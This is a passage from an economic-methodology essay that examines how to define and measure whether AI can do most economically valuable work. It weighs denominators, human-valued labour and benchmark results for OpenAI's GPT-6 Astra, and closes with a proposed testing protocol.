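Dominski, Boes and Lee (2026), in *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, split 19,281 O*NET tasks into 99,157 steps and had language models from three companies rate each step. One question was whether people keep an advantage over AI. The models were to answer yes if a person does the step more effectively, if the law or an institution requires a person, or if the step would lose its value if AI did it.

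According to one of the models, people had the advantage over early chatbots in steps that take up 80% of the time spent preparing a tax return. Against newer AI that can reason through long problems, that share fell to 20%, leaving only talking to the client and authorising the return.

If a step loses its value because a machine does it, a better machine shouldn't restore that value. The fall from 80% to 20% therefore probably reflects steps that people had just done better than machines. Because Dominski and colleagues combine all three grounds in one yes-or-no answer, the rating doesn't show how much work is valued because a person does it.

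This rating makes up only one third of their final exposure score. The rest depends on how much time AI could save and whether it could complete the work alone. A step that AI could do instantly and unaided, but that nobody wanted from a machine, could score 67 out of 100, although it should score zero if having a person do it is part of the service.

Asking about loss of value separately would help, but the answers would still be language models' guesses about what people want. Experiments with real buyers would give better evidence but would be far too expensive to run for 99,157 steps.

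### Does the preference last?

Some human services disappeared once machines were good enough. In 1950 more than 90,000 Americans worked as lift operators, greeting passengers as well as working the controls. By 1959 over 90% of new lifts were self-service, and the occupation later died out. When sound films put cinema orchestras out of work around 1930, the American musicians' union campaigned against recorded music, but audiences kept buying tickets.

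IBM's Deep Blue computer beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and a phone can now beat any grandmaster. People still follow tournaments between humans, and organisers ban players who secretly use a computer. Chess fans want to watch a contest between people, whereas most lift passengers just wanted to get to the right floor. But few people make a living from playing chess, so its survival doesn't show that work valued because a person does it makes up a large part of the economy.

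Imas gives Starbucks as a more ordinary example. The company automated more of its coffee-making and used fewer workers, then decided this had been a mistake and began hiring more baristas per store. Its chief executive said handwritten notes on cups had encouraged customers to stay, but he also credited ceramic cups and better seats. Customers may have cared more about good service and a comfortable chair than about whether a person served them.

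Imas expects people to spend more on work valued because a person does it as they get richer. He argues in his essay that artisans declined because most households needed the cheaper machine-made goods, so richer households may choose differently. He counts nearly 50 million American workers already in what he calls the relational sector, which includes education, care and hospitality. In the comments on the essay, Philip Trammell objects that people are hundreds of times richer than in the Dark Ages but still spend almost nothing on human performers, because there are so many new things to buy.

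Trammell's objection is a good reason not to assume that human-valued work will grow. But if the weights are fixed at today's pay, neither forecast would change AI's share.

### When buyers don't know

A preference for human work affects sales only if buyers know whether a person did it. Chen and colleagues analysed an online test in which 11,123 people judged whether each of 50 pictures was made by a person or by AI. The median score was 60%, not much better than guessing.

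Respondents also named a favourite picture. Among those who most disliked AI art, 47% chose one made by AI, compared with 60% of those who most liked it. But in every opinion group, between a third and two fifths of respondents chose an AI picture and believed that a person had made it. The test ran on a blog, whose readers may not be typical art buyers. The test still shows that many people who object to AI art can enjoy it if they aren't told that AI made it.

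If a gallery sells AI pictures as human work, its sales will include the premium that buyers pay for human work, even though no human made the pictures. Buyers get pictures they like, but not the human origin they paid extra for. AI should get credit for the price the pictures would have fetched with an honest label, but not for the premium, because otherwise a seller could raise AI's share by lying.

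### Include, exclude or report separately

Suppose the $10,000 of care and the $5,000 of advice in the example economy are both human-valued. There are three ways to treat them:

| Rule | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Include them as work AI can't do | $63,150 ÷ $130,000 | 48.6% |
| Exclude them from both figures | $63,150 ÷ $115,000 | 54.9% |
| Report them separately | Three shares of $130,000 | 48.6% AI can do, 39.9% other work AI can't do, 11.5% human-valued |

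Excluding work valued because a person does it makes sense for a measure of AI's technical ability, since tastes and laws can change while the technology stays the same. AI Impacts' survey instructions have an effect similar to this exclusion.

But the Charter's phrase refers to economically valuable work, and concerts and care are valuable. Excluding work that is valued because a person does it also gives anyone who wants AI to pass the threshold a reason to put difficult work in that category. If such work is included, someone who wants AI to fail can claim that clients would never accept advice from a machine.

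Reporting human-valued work separately is the best rule for the Charter's phrase, because readers can see how much depends on the label. If a single figure is needed, it should include human-valued work in the total. Under either rule, an analyst should call work human-valued only if the law requires a person to do it or if buyers pay less for equally good work when they know a machine did it.

### Why this matters more for "all" than for "most"

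If AI could do everything in the example except the $15,000 of human-valued work, its share would be 88.5% with that work included and 100% with it excluded. AI could therefore do "most" of the work under either rule, but "all" of it only if human-valued work is excluded. If human-valued work is included, AI can never do all work, however capable it becomes, as long as there is even one professional footballer.

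Definitions that require AI to succeed in every occupation have the same problem. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition covers every primarily non-physical occupation, which presumably includes clergy. If congregations want sermons from someone who shares their faith, AI might never meet the definition, even if it wrote better sermons than any priest.

Human-valued work would have to be at least half of the total to rule out "most" by itself. The 50 million jobs in Imas's relational sector are only about 31% of the 160 million in the United States, so they would not be enough even if AI could do none of that work. How we count human-valued work can decide whether AI does "most" work only if AI's share is already fairly close to one half, as in the example economy.

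## Checking a claim that the threshold has been crossed

Since a small change in the denominator can move the same AI above or below one half, nobody can check a bare claim that AI now does most economically valuable work. Somebody has to fill in the missing choices first:

1. Write down the denominator: the unit, the weights, whether the total is labour income or output, the date of the weights, which work it includes, and whether value means price or welfare.
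2. Write down what AI has to do to get credit for a piece of work.
3. Calculate the share, keeping untested work separate from work that AI has failed at.
4. Change one choice at a time and calculate the share again.
5. Report the range of results and the choice that moves the share most.

The first two steps should come before anyone looks at test results, because it is easy to find good reasons for a denominator that gives the answer you wanted.

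### Tests for the numerator

One decision in the second step is whether to credit AI with work it could do or only with work it already does. "Outperform" refers to ability, so low adoption doesn't refute a claim that AI has crossed the Charter's threshold. Wide adoption doesn't prove the claim either, since a firm may use a chatbot to save money even though its staff do the work better.

Another question is whether AI has to work alone. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, OpenAI's agents finished 46% of its own two- to four-hour research tasks without human help by October 2026, up from 23% in March. For four- to eight-hour tasks, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. People often have to supervise the agents closely because work that looks finished can contain serious mistakes.

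"Highly autonomous" suggests that supervised work shouldn't count. A looser test could count it but subtract the time people spend checking. In the example economy, if someone paid the same as the original worker spends 12 minutes checking each hour of AI's work, AI's share of the wage bill falls by a fifth, from 52.4% to 41.9%. Less than three minutes of checking per hour would be enough to bring it down to 50%.

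The result also depends on which people the AI is compared with. An AI that is better than 60% of accountants beats the median accountant but fails the Forecasting Research Institute's test, which uses the 90th percentile. The test should also specify which tools the person may use. Someone with access to the same AI can always hand in its work as their own, so the AI could hardly ever beat them on quality.

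The last decision is how much AI may cost. Suppose it costs $30 for each hour of work it replaces. If it has to be cheaper than the worker, only the work of analysts and managers counts, and AI's share falls to 37.8%. If it may cost up to five times as much as the worker, the share stays at 52.4%.

### The example economy's results

This table shows the results for the example economy. The starting point is all paid work in the richer region, weighted by pay before AI changed any prices. The weights are based on pay unless the table mentions hours, workers or a count of occupations.

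| Choice | Version | AI's share | More than half? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Wage bill, fixed weights | 52.4% | Yes |
| Unit | Occupations where AI can do more than half of the work | 60% | Yes |
| | Occupations where AI can do at least 80% | 40% | No |
| Weights | Workers | 42% | No |
| | Hours | 43.75% | No |
| Total | Output, counting only pay for work AI can do | 27.3% | No |
| | Output, with most equipment in building and transport | 44.7% | No |
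| | Output, with most equipment in the analysts' sector | 57.3% | Yes |
| Date | Weights after a 90% price cut, elasticity 0.5 | 26% | No |
| | Weights after a 90% price cut, elasticity 2 | 92% | Yes |
| Included work | Desk occupations | 70.4% | Yes |
| | Cognitive work in all occupations, by hours | 62.5% | Yes |
| Benchmark | Desk work tested, all other work counted as zero | 48.2% | No |
| Country | Both regions, market exchange rates | 41.0% | No |
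| | Both regions, purchasing power | 32.1% | No |
| | Both regions, by hours | 16.75% | No |
| Unpaid work | Included at $15 an hour | 49.0% | No |
| Meaning of value | Extra weight for poorer buyers (η = 1) | 43.4% | No |
| Human-valued work | Included as work AI can't do | 48.6% | No |
| | Excluded | 54.9% | Yes |
| Numerator | Minus 12 minutes of checking per hour | 41.9% | No |
| | Only where AI at $30 an hour is cheaper | 37.8% | No |

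The results range from 16.75% to 92%. The lowest figure comes from changing both the country and the weights. Among single changes, changing the date of the weights moves the share most, but only after AI has become cheap and buyers have responded. Before that, using total output has the largest effect, lowering the share by 25 points.

Changing choices one at a time can miss their combined effect. Adding unpaid work at $15 an hour gives 49.0%, and counting human-valued work as work AI can't do gives 48.6%. Doing both gives 46.1%.

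A claim is much safer if the whole range falls on one side of 50%, but that standard is hard to meet. Even AI that could do 95% of the work in every group would be credited with only 49.4% of output under the strictest calculation.

### What OpenAI claimed in 2026

Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, estimated in 2026 that the company had made about 80% of the progress needed for AGI. This doesn't mean that AI can do 80% of work. If the threshold were half of all work, and progress were proportional to the share AI can do, 80% progress would mean that AI can do 40% of work. He could also have meant the share of research problems solved, or have been giving an impression.

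OpenAI launched its GPT-6 Astra model on 3 September. The company's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition, and ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era" (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra As AI Race Intensifies* quotes him as saying, "For me personally, I do think we're there".

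Reporters disagreed about whether this was the company's position. *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026) reported that OpenAI said the model likely marked the onset of AGI, and quoted the Charter's definition. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* noted that the launch materials made no such formal claim. Days earlier, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had reportedly called AGI "a very poorly defined term", according to Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra*.

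Brockman didn't name a denominator, so the first step of the procedure can't be completed from his remark. The Next Web (2026) described the launch framing as "about arrival rather than arithmetic".

### What the launch results measured

The best case for Brockman's view is that Astra can do many kinds of computer work with little help. Business Standard divides the Charter's definition into breadth and autonomy, and judges that Astra has moved further towards autonomy than any earlier OpenAI model. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, and took about 40 minutes per task. The previous model scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes.

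Astra also scored 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, a set of multi-step professional assignments, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests whether a model can automate a workflow. These scores are shares of tasks completed or points earned, so they don't show how often Astra beats a person. The launch page does compare Astra with people on ARC-AGI-3, but that benchmark consists of unfamiliar puzzle games rather than paid work.

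GDPval, which compares AI's work with professionals' work, would have been more relevant, but the launch results didn't include it. Nearly two months later, EconoTimes (2026) reported that OpenAI had still given no GDPval result for Astra.

OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. It scored 6.2 percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra on GDPval v2, an internal test of longer projects in consulting, finance and design, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*. The gain shows progress, but its significance for the threshold depends on whether the score rose from, say, 40% to 46.2% or from 80% to 86.2%.

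By the earlier rough estimate, the original GDPval covers only 18% of American pay, so even a perfect score on it would not have shown that Astra had crossed the threshold. To reach half of all pay, Astra would also need to outperform people at 39% of the untested work.

### Other tests, other totals

Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) reject economy-wide weights in *GDPx*, a newer benchmark. They argue that building a benchmark from shares of GDP or from O*NET is a mistake, because they expect AI's first trillion dollars of revenue to come from a few sectors. They test 11 fields, including chip design, law and finance, and deliberately leave out government, real estate and insurance.

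This makes sense for tracking the most advanced models but not for applying the Charter's phrase, because it selects work by how much AI companies might earn from it, which excludes most of what people do. The scores don't help Brockman's case either. Astra scored 9.6% and the best model 12%, according to Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi*, and every model scored zero in law. Safety filters lowered Astra's score, and it ranks first when the three fields they affected are excluded. The tasks are also meant to be very hard, so 9.6% isn't an estimate of how much work Astra can do in the fields tested.

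Head Topics' *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra scores higher on new everyday task benchmark* reports that Astra scored 80% on an OpenAI test of everyday tasks, such as shopping and budgeting, compared with 49.3% for GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025. OpenAI started with time-use surveys but then asked ChatGPT users what they wanted help with. The test therefore includes planning meals for a parent with diabetes, which can be done by text but takes far less time than cooking the meals.

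Using 80% as AI's share of unpaid work in the example economy would raise AI's overall share from 49.0% to 59.5%. That would be a mistake, because the users chose tasks they thought an AI assistant could help with.

### Which totals the evidence could support

| What counts | Evidence by early December 2026 | Does it show that AI can do most of it? |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' Last Exam | Astra scored 59.3% | It scored more than half, but not in a comparison with people |
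| Tasks like those in GDPval | A gain of 6.2 points for GPT-6.2 Astra on version 2 | Not without the score itself |
| Freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index | 15.8% for the best system in July, Anthropic's Fable 5 | No |
| American work, by pay | Tests of a small part of the total | No |
| American work, by hours | Purely digital tasks take up 48.9% of labour time | No, and software alone would fall short |
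| The world's work | No representative test | No |

Measured by hours worked, the claim is almost certainly false even for the United States. Astra is software, and if it outperformed people at every purely digital task and did nothing else, it would cover just under half of those hours. Connecting it to cameras or robots could raise that share, but OpenAI's launch results give no evidence of how well it would do physical work.

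The claim is possible but unproven when work is measured by pay. If purely digital tasks account for about 58% of American wages, Astra would have to outperform people at about 86% of that work to cross the threshold. Its score on AutomationBench makes this doubtful, although failing a difficult test doesn't prove that a system would fail at most ordinary work.

### Ability and use

The gap between what AI could do and what people use it for can be very large. Massenkoff and McCrory (2026), of Anthropic, developed a measure called observed exposure. It combines ratings of which tasks a language model could speed up with data on how people use Claude at work, and weights automated use more heavily than help with a task. In computer and mathematical occupations, language models could in theory speed up 94% of tasks, but observed use covered only 33%.

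Neither figure measures the share of tasks at which AI outperforms people, which is the numerator for the Charter's phrase. The 94% includes tasks that AI only speeds up, and the 33% depends on what people choose to do with one company's product. The true share could be below 33%, because people also use AI for work it does worse than they would.

Better test results don't reliably lead to more use. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2 December 2026) compared GDPval gains between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 with growth in use across 19 kinds of department. The correlation was 0.34, so the gains account for only about 12% of the variation in growth. With so few departments, a correlation of that size could easily be due to chance.

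Spending data suggest that people still supervise most AI use. Economists at Ramp, a corporate card company, reasoned that AI agents working alone would keep working through weekends. But Sunday's share of businesses' AI use fell from 9.8% in late 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, according to Freedom Bunker's *First Jevons Broke, Now The Agents Are Missing* (2026). Sunday's share of card transactions was about the same, at 6.5%. These data show how firms use AI, and some firms may supervise systems that could work without supervision.

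### The Microsoft contract

For several years, OpenAI's definition of AGI had financial consequences because its agreement with Microsoft would limit Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI reached AGI. In December 2024, The Information reported that the companies had defined AGI for this purpose as systems that could generate at least $100 billion in profits.

A profit test is attractive in a contract because accountants can audit profits, and nobody has to decide how to weight roofing against surgery. But profit is a poor guide to what AI can do. A company could make $100 billion in profit from advertising in a chatbot that did little work, while a company whose AI could do every job might make no profit if competitors sold equally good systems at cost.

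By a test of annual profit, OpenAI would be very far from AGI even if Astra could do all the work in the world. Freedom Bunker, citing the Financial Times, reports that OpenAI had an operating loss of about $13.5 billion in one quarter of 2026. OpenAI told investors that it expected revenue of $105 billion in 2027. To make $100 billion of profit that year, it would have to keep its costs to $5 billion.

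The reported wording is also ambiguous. If "could generate" refers to future profits, somebody has to judge a forecast, and audited accounts lose most of their advantage.

In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. A panel can examine what a system does instead of what it earns, so the change brought the test closer to the Charter's definition, but it also brought back the problem of choosing a denominator. Without an agreed definition of "most economically valuable work", one expert might count hours worked worldwide while another counted American wages, and both could defend their answer.

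An amendment in April 2026 ended the link between AGI and the companies' payments to each other, so Brockman's remark in September didn't affect those payments.

### A wording for forecasts and contracts

A usable definition has to settle the choices in advance. This version uses American data and fixed weights so that two people with the same test results would reach the same answer:

> An AI system crosses the threshold if, by 31 December 2032, independent testers find that it can do more than half of paid work in the United States, weighted by 2024 pay. The total covers all tasks in O*NET 29.2, including physical tasks, but excludes unpaid work. Each task has a fixed weight, which is its share of working time in its occupation multiplied by the occupation's total labour income in 2024, including that of the self-employed. The testers draw 1,000 tasks at random, with each task's chance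 of selection proportional to its weight, and use a different example each time a task is repeated. They compare the system's work with that of a person of median skill in the occupation who does not use AI. The system may control any robot on sale, but it gets no human help after the initial request, and it may cost no more than the person's 2024 pay for the task, adjusted for inflation. It passes a task if at least two of three experienced assessors prefer its work. Where possible, the assessors do not know who or what did the work. Ties, tasks the testers cannot complete, and tasks that only people may legally do count as failures. The system crosses the threshold if it passes at least 532 tasks.

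Because tasks with more weight are more likely to enter the sample, the unweighted pass rate estimates the weighted share. The pass mark is 532 instead of 501 because a sample of 1,000 has a margin of error of about three percentage points. Sampling this way also avoids GDPval's problem of leaving most work untested, but testing a thousand tasks, many of them physical, would be expensive.

A forecaster can change the date or the 50% without rewriting the rest. A contract should also specify who chooses and pays the testers, and include the finished table of weights, since two analysts could estimate working time differently from the same data.
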